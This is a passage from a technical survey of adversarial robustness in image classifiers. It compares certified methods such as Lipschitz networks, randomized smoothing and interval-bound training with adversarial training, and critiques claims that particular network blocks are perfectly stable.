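where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other quantities are constants that they estimated from the results, some of them adjusted for the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

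They used the fitted formula to choose a better balance of model size and data, and reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. The previous record under AutoAttack was about 71 per cent. The training used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also found that earlier networks had been larger than necessary. With the same training compute as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million parameters did slightly better than the record holder's network with 267 million.

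The fitted curve levels off near 90 per cent. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching that level would take an estimated total of about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times as many as the study used.

To see why the curve does not approach 100 per cent, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their network misclassified under attack. Three of them tried to classify the attacked images. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy would be 90.46 per cent. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had created a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent.

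The match between the fitted plateau and human accuracy is suggestive, but three participants from one team are a small sample. The curve also extrapolates far beyond the networks used to fit it, which were all of one type. The invalid images are stronger evidence that an epsilon of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show. A prediction that stays the same on those images may be wrong, so perfect robust accuracy would not be a sensible goal.

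The 73.71 per cent figure dates from 2024, and newer networks may have passed it. The loss of clean accuracy has persisted. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every robust network had lower clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where the architectures matched directly. The loss was smallest for the Euclidean norm with an epsilon of 0.5, where some robust networks were as accurate on clean images as the ordinary ones. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been much slower than on CIFAR-10.

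### Current figures

With generated training images, the best certified accuracy of a Lipschitz-constrained network on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 78.3 per cent for BRONet in 2025 to 81.7 per cent for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026. No later network of this kind appears to have surpassed LipNeXt. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* still named Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading certified methods in the Euclidean norm.

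The table lists results for the main methods. An asterisk marks networks trained with extra generated images. The BRONet figures come from the comparison in the LipNeXt paper. The smoothing certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

| Data | Method | Evidence | Norm | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt* | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
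| CIFAR-10 | BRONet* | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt* | Certified | Euclidean | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet* | Certified | Euclidean | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard smoothing | Certified | Euclidean | 0.5 | 75.3% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval-bound training | Certified | Maximum | 2/255 | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval-bound training | Certified | Maximum | 8/255 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
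| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training* | AutoAttack | Maximum | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt* | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet* | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
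| ImageNet | BRONet* | Certified | Euclidean | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | Standard smoothing | Certified | Euclidean | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | Certified | Euclidean | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Standard smoothing | Certified | Euclidean | 1 | 57% | 37% |

Robust accuracies are comparable only if the data, norm and epsilon all match. LipNeXt's 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 does not mean that it is more robust than the adversarially trained network with 73.7 per cent, because the first figure is for the Euclidean norm and the second is for the maximum norm. The maximum-norm attacker can make much larger total changes, but the Euclidean attacker can change a single value by more.

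The rows for interval-bound training and adversarial training at 8/255 have the same threat model. The adversarially trained network keeps 73.7 per cent accuracy under attack, while the interval-bound network has a certified accuracy of 32.0 per cent. The interval-bound results are from Gowal and colleagues' 2018 paper. Later methods do better, and a network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent at 2/255.

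LipNeXt's lead over BRONet comes partly from its size. The CIFAR-10 version in the table has 512 million parameters, compared with BRONet's 68 million. When Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters and no generated images, its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 71.2 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for BRONet. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, is only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet trained with them.

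Smoothing still certifies more images at larger radii, but needs many more forward passes. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 method certifies 37 per cent of images, against 22.4 per cent for LipNeXt, which needed a separate network for this radius. Their clean accuracies are 57 and 41.0 per cent respectively. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained version of smoothing certifies 58 per cent at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.424, so it can certify at most 55.8 per cent at 0.5. Smoothing with a pretrained diffusion model as a denoiser improves on the standard method shown in the table.

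### Where the gap comes from

The gap between the certified accuracy of a certified network and the accuracy of the best network under attack has three causes. A loose certificate misses some images on which the network is robust. The constraints or the training method make the network itself less accurate or less robust. The measured accuracy under attack is too high because it includes images that attacks not yet found would cause the network to misclassify.

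Measuring certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same network keeps lost capacity out of the comparison. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports AutoAttack results for SLL networks. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with corrected certified accuracy for the largest CIFAR-10 version, which has a clean accuracy of 73.3 per cent.

| Euclidean epsilon | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in percentage points |
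|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 5.5 |
| 72/255 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 9.7 |
| 108/255 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 13.1 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 39.4% | 18.8 |

The correction was needed because the original program added 10⁻⁶ to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the layers were no longer 1-Lipschitz. That program had reported a certified accuracy of 27.3 per cent at a radius of 1. The attack results apparently come from the original networks and the corrected certificates from retrained ones, so the gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are approximate.

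BRONet's gap also grows with epsilon, and Massena and colleagues found the same trend when they attacked their segmentation networks. They explain that a certificate assumes the largest change in the scores that the Lipschitz bound allows, which becomes harder for an attacker to achieve as epsilon grows. Certifying larger radii well would require networks that are more robust but less accurate.

Most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in these networks probably comes from loose certificates. A Lipschitz-constrained network with orthogonal layers and gradient-preserving activations is unlikely to mask gradients, because its gradients do not vanish. If the network's score equals the distance to the decision boundary, the certificate is exact and, as Béthune and colleagues point out, a single gradient step leads to the nearest adversarial example. Trained networks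 do not fully meet this condition.

Smoothing certificates are also loose because they use only the base classifier's vote shares. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used LiResNet as the base classifier and included its Lipschitz constant in the calculation. The estimated certified accuracy moved closer to the accuracy under a PGD attack. The paper presents this estimate as an approximation, not a guarantee, and notes that the attack should ideally have targeted the smoothed classifier directly.

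For interval-bound training, lost capacity lowers certified accuracy much more than loose certificates do. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 34.8 per cent under a PGD attack and a certified accuracy of 32.0 per cent. A loose certificate can therefore explain at most 2.8 points of the 41.7-point gap between its certified accuracy and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. The other 38.9 points are a difference in accuracy under attack, and the clean accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network was also 44 points lower. Some of this difference reflects six years of progress in model size and training data, so it overstates the effect of the interval bounds alone.

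Clean accuracy also helps to measure how much capacity Lipschitz-constrained networks lose, because a loose certificate has no effect on accuracy at an epsilon of zero. The largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only one point below the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for LipsFormer, which does not enforce its Lipschitz bound during training. The constraint therefore appears to reduce accuracy only a little on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on ImageNet.

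Larger networks recover part of this loss. When Hu and colleagues widened a 32-block LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, its clean accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 channels added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

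Enlarging a network can also lower its certified accuracy if there is too little training data. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing its size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also points to the amount of training data as a major limit, since the difficulty is in getting robust classifiers to work on new images.

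It is harder to measure how much accuracy undiscovered attacks would remove. The agreement between AutoAttack and BETA suggests that they would remove little from well-known adversarially trained networks, but they could remove most of the reported accuracy of a new defence that nobody else has attacked.

### HyCAS and other hybrids

Several researchers have tried to build networks with both strong certificates and high accuracy under attack. Dhar and colleagues' method, HyCAS, combines spectrally normalized convolutions with random filters and random masks inside the network. It can certify a prediction either by smoothing or by a Lipschitz bound of 2 on the scores averaged over the internal noise.

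On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 56.7 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In a separate comparison, combining the components of HyCAS raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 32.4 to 44.3 per cent, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at a maximum-norm epsilon of 8/255 from 57.5 to 70.1 per cent. On chest X-rays, HyCAS had an accuracy of 86.9 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best competing defence. The standard deviations were about 2.4 points.

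These results do not yet show that one network has both kinds of robustness, because Dhar and colleagues describe training with Gaussian noise for the certified results and adversarial training for the attack results. The two sets of results also use different norms. On CIFAR-10, a certificate needs a Euclidean radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation with a maximum norm of up to 8/255. HyCAS certifies only 23.4 per cent of images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5 per cent at 2, so most of its accuracy under the PGD attack is not certified.

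The attacks may also have been too weak. They kept the internal noise fixed while searching for a perturbation, but the evaluation drew fresh noise, so the perturbation may fit only the noise it was optimised for. Dhar and colleagues argue that fixing the noise keeps the gradients well defined, which makes gradient masking less likely. An attack that averages over many draws of the noise would still be a stronger test, and such attacks broke earlier randomised defences.

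The certificates have problems too:

- **Stacked blocks.** Dhar and colleagues prove that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and state that the same holds for a stack of blocks. In general, however, the constants of stacked blocks multiply. Their algorithm corrects for this by scaling down the last layer, which shrinks the margins by the same factor. The correction also depends on norms estimated with the power method, which can be too low.
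- **Choosing between certificates.** The algorithm returns whichever certificate has the larger radius, along with its prediction. Suppose smoothing predicts "cat" with a radius of 0.5 and the Lipschitz method predicts "dog" with a radius of 0.1. After a perturbation of length 0.3, the radius for "cat" may have fallen to 0.2 and the one for "dog" may have risen to 0.31. The algorithm would then answer "dog", although it had certified "cat" up to 0.5. Reporting the two certificates separately, as the paper also describes, avoids this problem.
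- **Baseline figures.** With noise of 0.25 and 100,000 samples, standard smoothing cannot certify any radius above about 0.95. Yet the paper lists certified accuracies of 10.5 and 15.7 per cent for it at a radius of 1 on two medical data sets. On ImageNet, it gives standard smoothing 48.7 per cent at 0.25 and zero at 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49 per cent at 0.5.

HyCAS's 56.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 is slightly below the 58 per cent that Salman and colleagues reached at the same radius in 2019. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long to run as the ordinary network it modifies. At the reported 5.14 milliseconds per pass, 100,000 passes for one CIFAR-10 certificate would take almost nine minutes.

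Combining noise with a Lipschitz constraint remains a reasonable idea, because each provides information that the other lacks. To test it convincingly, researchers would need to certify and attack the same trained network in the same norm, using attacks that average over the network's noise.

### When each kind of evidence is worth its cost

A Lipschitz certificate adds almost no prediction time, so its main drawback is lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this loss can be slight for small images and small Euclidean disturbances. The loss is much harder to justify on a task like ImageNet, where a system may gain only a tiny certified radius and make many more mistakes on undisturbed images.

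Smoothing suits a small number of important predictions where minutes of computation are acceptable, especially if the owner wants to keep a large pretrained classifier. Exact verification is better for small networks with a precise safety requirement, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition.

Adversarial training is more practical when accuracy matters and the permitted changes are too large or too varied to certify. It requires much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points. Its measured robustness can also drop when someone finds a better attack, so the owner of a deployed network has to keep testing it. A valid certificate still holds when better attacks are found, which matters most when attackers can study the network for years or when its owner cannot easily replace it.

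Certified networks also need attack tests, because a successful attack within the certified radius shows that the certifier is faulty. Comparing overall accuracies can miss such a fault. The faulty SLL program reported a certified accuracy of 27.3 per cent at a radius of 1, which was below the 39.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, as it would be for a correct certifier, so comparing the two figures did not reveal the error. Testers should attack each certified image within its own radius and also check the proof and the code that computes the bound.

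## Claims that particular activation blocks are perfectly stable

Designers sometimes present an activation block, a nonlinear unit or group of units with the weights tied to it, as stable by construction. "Perfect stability" has no standard definition, and the phrase could describe at least four different properties:

- Differences between inputs do not grow as they pass through the block.
- Some changes to the input have no effect on the output at all.
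- The network classifies every point in a data set correctly and robustly, provided that the classes are far enough apart.
- The network can still represent the same function after someone tampers with its hidden layer.

Real designs can have each of these properties, but none of them prevents small changes from ever altering a prediction, which can happen with any useful classifier.

### Why every classifier has fragile inputs

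Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" for one image and "dog" for another, and the two images are a Euclidean distance of 10 apart. If it predicts "cat" for an even blend of the two, the label changes somewhere in the second half of the path from the cat image to the dog image. Otherwise, it changes in the first half. Repeating this test on the half where the label changes gives, after 20 halvings, two images less than 0.00001 apart, only one of which is labeled "cat". Neither can have a certified radius larger than the distance between them, and further halvings make that distance as small as one likes.

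The argument holds for every architecture, including discontinuous networks. It requires only that the input space be connected, with no gap separating one part from the rest. If every input had a positive radius, the inputs labelled "cat" would form an open set, meaning that a small region around each one also lies in the set. All the other inputs would form another open set. But two non-empty open sets that do not overlap cannot fill a connected space.

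Digital images have gaps between them because each colour value is a whole number of brightness steps, but a similar conclusion holds. If we turn the cat image into the dog image by changing one colour value by one step at a time, the label has to change at some point, so two images that differ by a single step in a single value get different labels.

Flat outputs do not make a unit robust. For example, a unit that rounds its input to 0 or 1 has a constant output on each side of 0.5, so changing an input of 0.2 by less than 0.3 leaves the output at 0. But adding 0.02 to an input of 0.49 flips the output from 0 to 1. Rounding leaves inputs as close to the boundary as they were before. The jump also means that the unit has no finite Lipschitz constant.

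A classifier can be robust at every image in a test set if its boundaries run through the empty space between the classes. GloRo deliberately creates such a space with its abstain class, which keeps the certified "cat" and "dog" regions from touching. A claim of perfect stability can therefore be true only for a stated set of inputs or changes.

### Changes that have no effect

Some perturbations leave a network's output unchanged no matter how large they are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* that these perturbations exist because many layers map different inputs to the same output. For example, a linear layer with 3,072 inputs and 100 outputs has at least 2,972 independent directions in which changing the input does not affect the layer's output.

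The two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5 has one direction that leaves the score unchanged, since adding any multiple of (4, −3) to the image has no effect on it. But at the image (0.50, 0.51), a change of length just over 0.008 in the direction (−3, −4) flips the prediction. Because the attacker chooses the direction, a single harmful direction leaves the classifier vulnerable even if thousands of others are harmless.

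### Stable differential-equation blocks

A residual network changes its hidden values in separate steps. A neural ODE instead changes them continuously, following an ordinary differential equation that is solved numerically. This lets designers use stability theory from engineering.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built such a network, called SONet. Each block holds two sets of hidden values, x and z, that follow the equations

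dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx) and dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

Here σ is an activation function and γ is a small damping factor. Because the two weight matrices are W and −Wᵀ, the combined matrix A is skew-symmetric. Without the activation and the damping, the solution is the starting point multiplied by exp(tA), the same kind of orthogonal matrix that SOC uses. For example, with one unit in each set and W = 1, the point (x, z) moves around a circle, and any two such points stay the same distance apart as they move.

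According to the paper's theorem, the block with the full equations is Lyapunov stable if σ is strictly increasing and γ is positive. This means that for every tolerance δ there is a distance ε such that inputs within ε of each other lead to outputs within δ of each other, however long the equation runs.

This is weaker than a Lipschitz certificate because the theorem gives no formula for ε. The block is also not 1-Lipschitz. Suppose σ is tanh, W = 10 and the tiny damping is negligible. Starting from (1, 1), x falls and z rises at a rate of almost 1, so the point is near (0.5, 1.5) after half a unit of time. A point starting at (0, 0) never moves. The distance between the two points grows from 1.41 to 1.58, although the proof includes a claim that this length cannot increase. That claim is true of the circular motion but not of the equations with an activation function.

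The experiments also set γ to zero, which the theorem does not allow. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a maximum-norm epsilon of 0.031, or about 8/255. SOBlock is a ResNet in which one stable block replaces the first layer. The last row is for an ordinary ResNet with adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW attack | SPSA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
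| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

Under PGD, SOBlock appears to beat adversarial training without losing clean accuracy. But the CW attack, which optimizes differences between class scores instead of cross-entropy, finds an adversarial example for every image. SPSA does not use the network's gradients, yet it succeeds far more often than 1,000 steps of PGD, a typical sign of gradient masking.

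Huang and colleagues traced the gradient masking to the solver, which adapts its step sizes to each input. In one run, the solver's first step ended at time 0.262 when the attack began and at 0.244 after 1,000 iterations. These shifts disturb the gradients that PGD follows. With two fixed-step solvers, SOBlock kept a clean accuracy of 92 to 94 per cent, but its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Similarly, a neural ODE without the skew-symmetric design had an accuracy under 20-step PGD of 42.7 per cent with an adaptive solver and zero with fixed steps.

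The fixed-step result alone is not conclusive, because a coarse solver can destroy the stability of the exact equation. In the circular example, one forward Euler step of size 1 multiplies every distance by √2. But the CW and SPSA attacks succeeded against the networks with their adaptive solver, so the networks were vulnerable even without the fixed-step solver.

The dynamical systems approach can still lead to valid certificates. Convex potential layers also come from this approach, but their proof covers the discrete step that the program computes and gives an explicit Lipschitz constant of 1.

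### Saturating and winner-take-all units

A saturating unit's output hardly changes once its input is large enough. Some defences push units into these flat regions so that small perturbations have almost no effect. The computed gradient can then vanish, as it does with very large scores, even though the decision boundary is still just as close to the input.

A winner-take-all unit keeps the largest values in a group and sets the rest to zero. A unit that keeps one value turns (1.00, 0.99) into (1.00, 0). Raising the second value by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 1.01), so the output moves 1.42, or 71 times as far as the input. Near a tie, this ratio has no upper limit. GroupSort avoids this problem by reordering the values without discarding any.

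Winner-take-all networks have many jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the output nearby. This can defeat a simple gradient attack, but it does not remove the adversarial examples. Later attacks eliminated most of the reported robustness of both saturated and winner-take-all networks. For saturated networks, attackers rescaled the scores or took the gradient before the flat part. For winner-take-all networks, they estimated the slope from the outputs at many nearby points.

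Saturation can still help prove robustness. The capped ReLU, for example, tightens local Lipschitz bounds, but the certificate then comes from the computed bound rather than from saturation alone.

### Networks built from distances

Maximum-norm distance networks have the strongest theoretical case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum with a unit that measures how far its input is from a stored vector w:

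u(x) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If w is (0.2, 0.7) and x is (0.5, 0.6), the absolute differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the unit returns the larger one plus b, which is 0.3 + b. Changing each input value by at most 0.05 changes each difference by at most 0.05, so the largest difference also changes by at most 0.05. The same limit applies to every unit, so each layer is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, as is any stack of these layers. The certified radius is M/2. The unit needs no separate activation function.

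Stability depends on the choice of norm. In a layer of four identical units that measure Euclidean distance, a perturbation can move all four outputs by its full length, so the output vector moves twice as far as the input.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that large enough distance networks can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. A follow-up, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), proves that they can reach "perfect certified robustness" on a data set. The theorem requires any two images from different classes to be more than 2r apart in the maximum norm. A network with one hidden unit per image can then certify every image at radius r:

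1. Hidden unit i stores image i, so its output dᵢ is the distance from the input to that image.
2. The output unit for a class stores a large number C for each hidden unit whose image belongs to the class and 0 for the others. Its bias is −C.
3. The largest difference comes from the nearest image in the class, for which it is C − dᵢ. After adding the bias, the output is minus the distance to that image.
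4. At a stored image, the correct class scores 0 and every rival scores below −2r. The margin is more than 2r, so the certified radius is more than r.

The network is a nearest-neighbour classifier. With one cat at 0.2 and one dog at 0.8 on a line, it certifies a radius of 0.3 at both points. At 0.5 the scores are equal and the radius is zero, as it must be at a decision boundary.

Common data sets meet the theorem's condition. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual epsilon of 8/255, and for MNIST it is 0.369, compared with an epsilon of 0.3. But the 100 per cent applies only to the images that the network stores, and comparing a new image's pixels with the nearest stored image is a poor way to recognise it. For CIFAR-10, the hidden layer would also need about 154 million weights (50,000 × 3,072), which equals nd in the law of robustness.

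*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* contrasts this theorem with an earlier result that, for conventional networks, interval bounds cannot certify even some sets of three well-separated points at the full radius r. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) also builds a robust classifier from distance functions, but approximates it with a ReLU network. Its upper bound on the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of input values. Distance units represent the finite data set directly, so they avoid that growth.

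Trained networks certify far fewer new images. The first paper reported certified accuracies of 93.1 per cent on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3 and 35.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both using a distance network with a small conventional network on top. The distance network alone reached 33.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the second paper raised this to 40.1 per cent with better training.

Training is difficult because only the largest difference affects a unit's output, so the gradient reaches just one of its weights. Both papers therefore start with a smoother p-norm, usually with p = 8, and raise p to about 1,000 during training. A p-norm layer with d inputs can have a maximum-norm Lipschitz constant as high as d^(1/p). For a six-layer network with 5,120 units per layer, the bound for the whole network is about 600 at p = 8 and 1.05 at p = 1,000. A large margin early in training is therefore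 weak evidence of robustness.

With the original hinge loss, only 1.62 per cent of the training images reached the target margin, and the share stayed below 2.5 per cent even after very long training. The improved method starts with cross-entropy and shifts to a hinge loss as p grows. It reached 40.1 per cent, well above the 32.0 per cent that Gowal and colleagues certified with interval bounds, but well below the 73.7 per cent that adversarial training reached under AutoAttack.

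### Kolmogorov–Arnold representations

In 1956 and 1957, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. One version of their theorem writes a function of n variables between 0 and 1 as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ g(Σⱼ λⱼφᵢ(xⱼ)),

where i runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and j from 1 to n. The inner functions φᵢ and the numbers λⱼ are the same for every f, and only the outer function g depends on it. The theorem inspired Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn the shapes of one-variable curves instead of using fixed activation functions.

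In *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025) ask whether the representation still works when an adversary distorts the hidden values φᵢ(xⱼ). The distortion h can be any member of a countable collection (one whose members can be numbered) of continuous transformations with continuous inverses. Dzhenzher and Freedman prove that a single choice of inner functions works for the whole collection, so that for every f and every h, some outer function g restores f exactly.

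The proof assumes that the designer knows the distortion and may choose a new g for it. If g(u) = u² and the adversary doubles u, the new function (u/2)² restores the original output. With the old g, the output would be four times too large. Dzhenzher and Freedman point out that their adversary corrupts the network's inner workings, not its inputs. The repaired network computes exactly the same f as before, so it keeps any adversarial examples that f has.

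They could not extend the result to continuous families of distortions, such as all possible shifts of the hidden values. As the distortion varies, points where g must take very different values can get closer together. If g has to fall from ⅓ to −⅓ over a distance of 0.001, its slope must average about −667, and the required slope gets steeper without limit as the points approach each other.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations* (Dzhenzher, 2026) removes the need to choose a new g, at the price of an approximate result. An adversary may add a different number between −C and C to each of m hidden sums, and the same g works for all these shifts. The designer has to know C in advance. The error is at most

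ω(γ(m − 1)) + ‖f‖ n/(m − n).

Here ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f, ω(d) is the most that f can change when no input moves by more than d, and γ is a grid spacing below 1/m. For two inputs and five hidden sums, the second term is two thirds of ‖f‖, which is not much better than the error of at most ‖f‖ from always outputting zero. Reducing the second term to 1 per cent of ‖f‖ takes 202 hidden sums.

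The inner functions in this construction are staircases. Their flat steps are so far apart that a shift of C cannot turn one into another, which makes the rises between them steep. In an example with two inputs, five hidden sums, C = 0.1, a grid spacing of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1 between the shifted steps, moving the second input by 0.01 across a rise changes a hidden sum by about 6. This is 60 times the largest shift the theorem allows. A hidden layer can therefore tolerate direct changes to its values and still be extremely sensitive to its input.

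A second paper, *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026), extends the exact result to functions with jumps and to unbounded functions. Its proof shows that a suitable g exists but not how to compute it. Dzhenzher presents the theorem as a guarantee of structural robustness for KANs and lists adversarial attacks among the disturbances it models. But the designer must again adjust g to each distortion, which the owner of a deployed classifier cannot do for an attack nobody has noticed.

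These theorems do not protect KANs from ordinary adversarial examples. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked three KAN image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a maximum-norm epsilon of 8/255. Without a defence, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 76–86 per cent to 2–8 per cent. Adversarial training raised the best accuracy under attack to 54.6 per cent.

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), reports that KANs have inherent safety advantages over conventional networks. This is compatible with the benchmark's findings, because the benchmark compares KANs only with one another, and a KAN can be more robust than a conventional network and still fail on most attacked images. In the other comparisons that Meymani and Razavi-Far review, KANs are sometimes more robust than conventional networks and sometimes less.

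The benchmark's own certificates should be treated with caution. It lists a mean certified radius of 1.18 for one KAN under randomized smoothing with noise of 0.25. But the stated test setting uses only 64 noisy copies per image, which supports a radius of at most about 0.32 at 99.9 per cent confidence, even if all 64 copies receive the same label.

### Stable networks that exist but are hard to obtain

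The distance-network theorem proves that a robust network exists, while training finds a much less robust one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove a related result for ReLU networks. They construct a large family of two-class problems and matching data distributions. For each, they fix the number of layers and units before drawing the training and validation data. If there are enough data, three statements hold together with high probability:

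- Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation data correctly.
- Every network of that size is unstable. A single perturbation, smaller than any limit set in advance and confined to at most two input values, makes the network's output wrong at several of the data points.
- Another network, of a different size, is correct at every data point and everywhere within a small distance of it.

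Bastounis and colleagues conclude that accurate and stable networks exist but that standard deep learning does not find them. The second conclusion applies to every network of the fixed size, regardless of training method, so better optimisation or adversarial training cannot help. The remedy is a network whose size depends on the data. The distance-network construction likewise adds a unit for every image, and the law of robustness requires more parameters as the data set grows.

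The theorem is less informative about the networks people use. The number of examples it requires grows with the product of the layer widths, raised to the power 3/2. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, that is about a billion examples times an unspecified constant, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. The problems in the theorem are also specially constructed, and it does not show that the same result holds for photographs.

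The network in the third statement is guaranteed to be stable only within a tiny distance, (Cn)⁻⁴, where C is the constant and n is the size of the larger data set divided by the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 training images, at most 1,000 validation images, a 10 per cent chance of failure and C = 1, this distance is 10⁻¹⁶. The result proves that a fixed architecture can rule out stability, but it does not guarantee a network that is stable over a useful distance.

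A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for some standard training problems, no randomized algorithm can compute a network close to the minimum loss with probability above one half, even though such networks exist. An existence proof therefore cannot replace a bound on the trained network.

### What a claim about a block has to supply

Suppose someone places an orthogonal layer in front of the ResNet-56 whose prediction flips after a change of about 0.07. The layer preserves every distance, so no block could do better at keeping perturbations from growing. But it also passes each perturbation on at full length, so a change of 0.07 at the corresponding input still flips the prediction. A block's stability alone therefore does not provide the guarantee that a Lipschitz certificate does.

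1. **A bound for the whole network.** It must limit how far the scores can move when the input changes, in the norm of the threat model. It also has to cover the program that runs, including any numerical solver and its rounding errors.
2. **A margin.** Shrinking perturbations does not help if the margin shrinks equally. A network that gives every image the same scores is perfectly stable and has a margin of zero.
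3. **A radius for each input.** It follows from the margin and the bound, and it gives testers a precise claim to attack.

Maximum-norm distance networks provide all three with one forward pass, so their 40.1 per cent is a certified accuracy. SONet's theorem guarantees that a suitable distance exists but does not give its value, so there is no radius to report or test.
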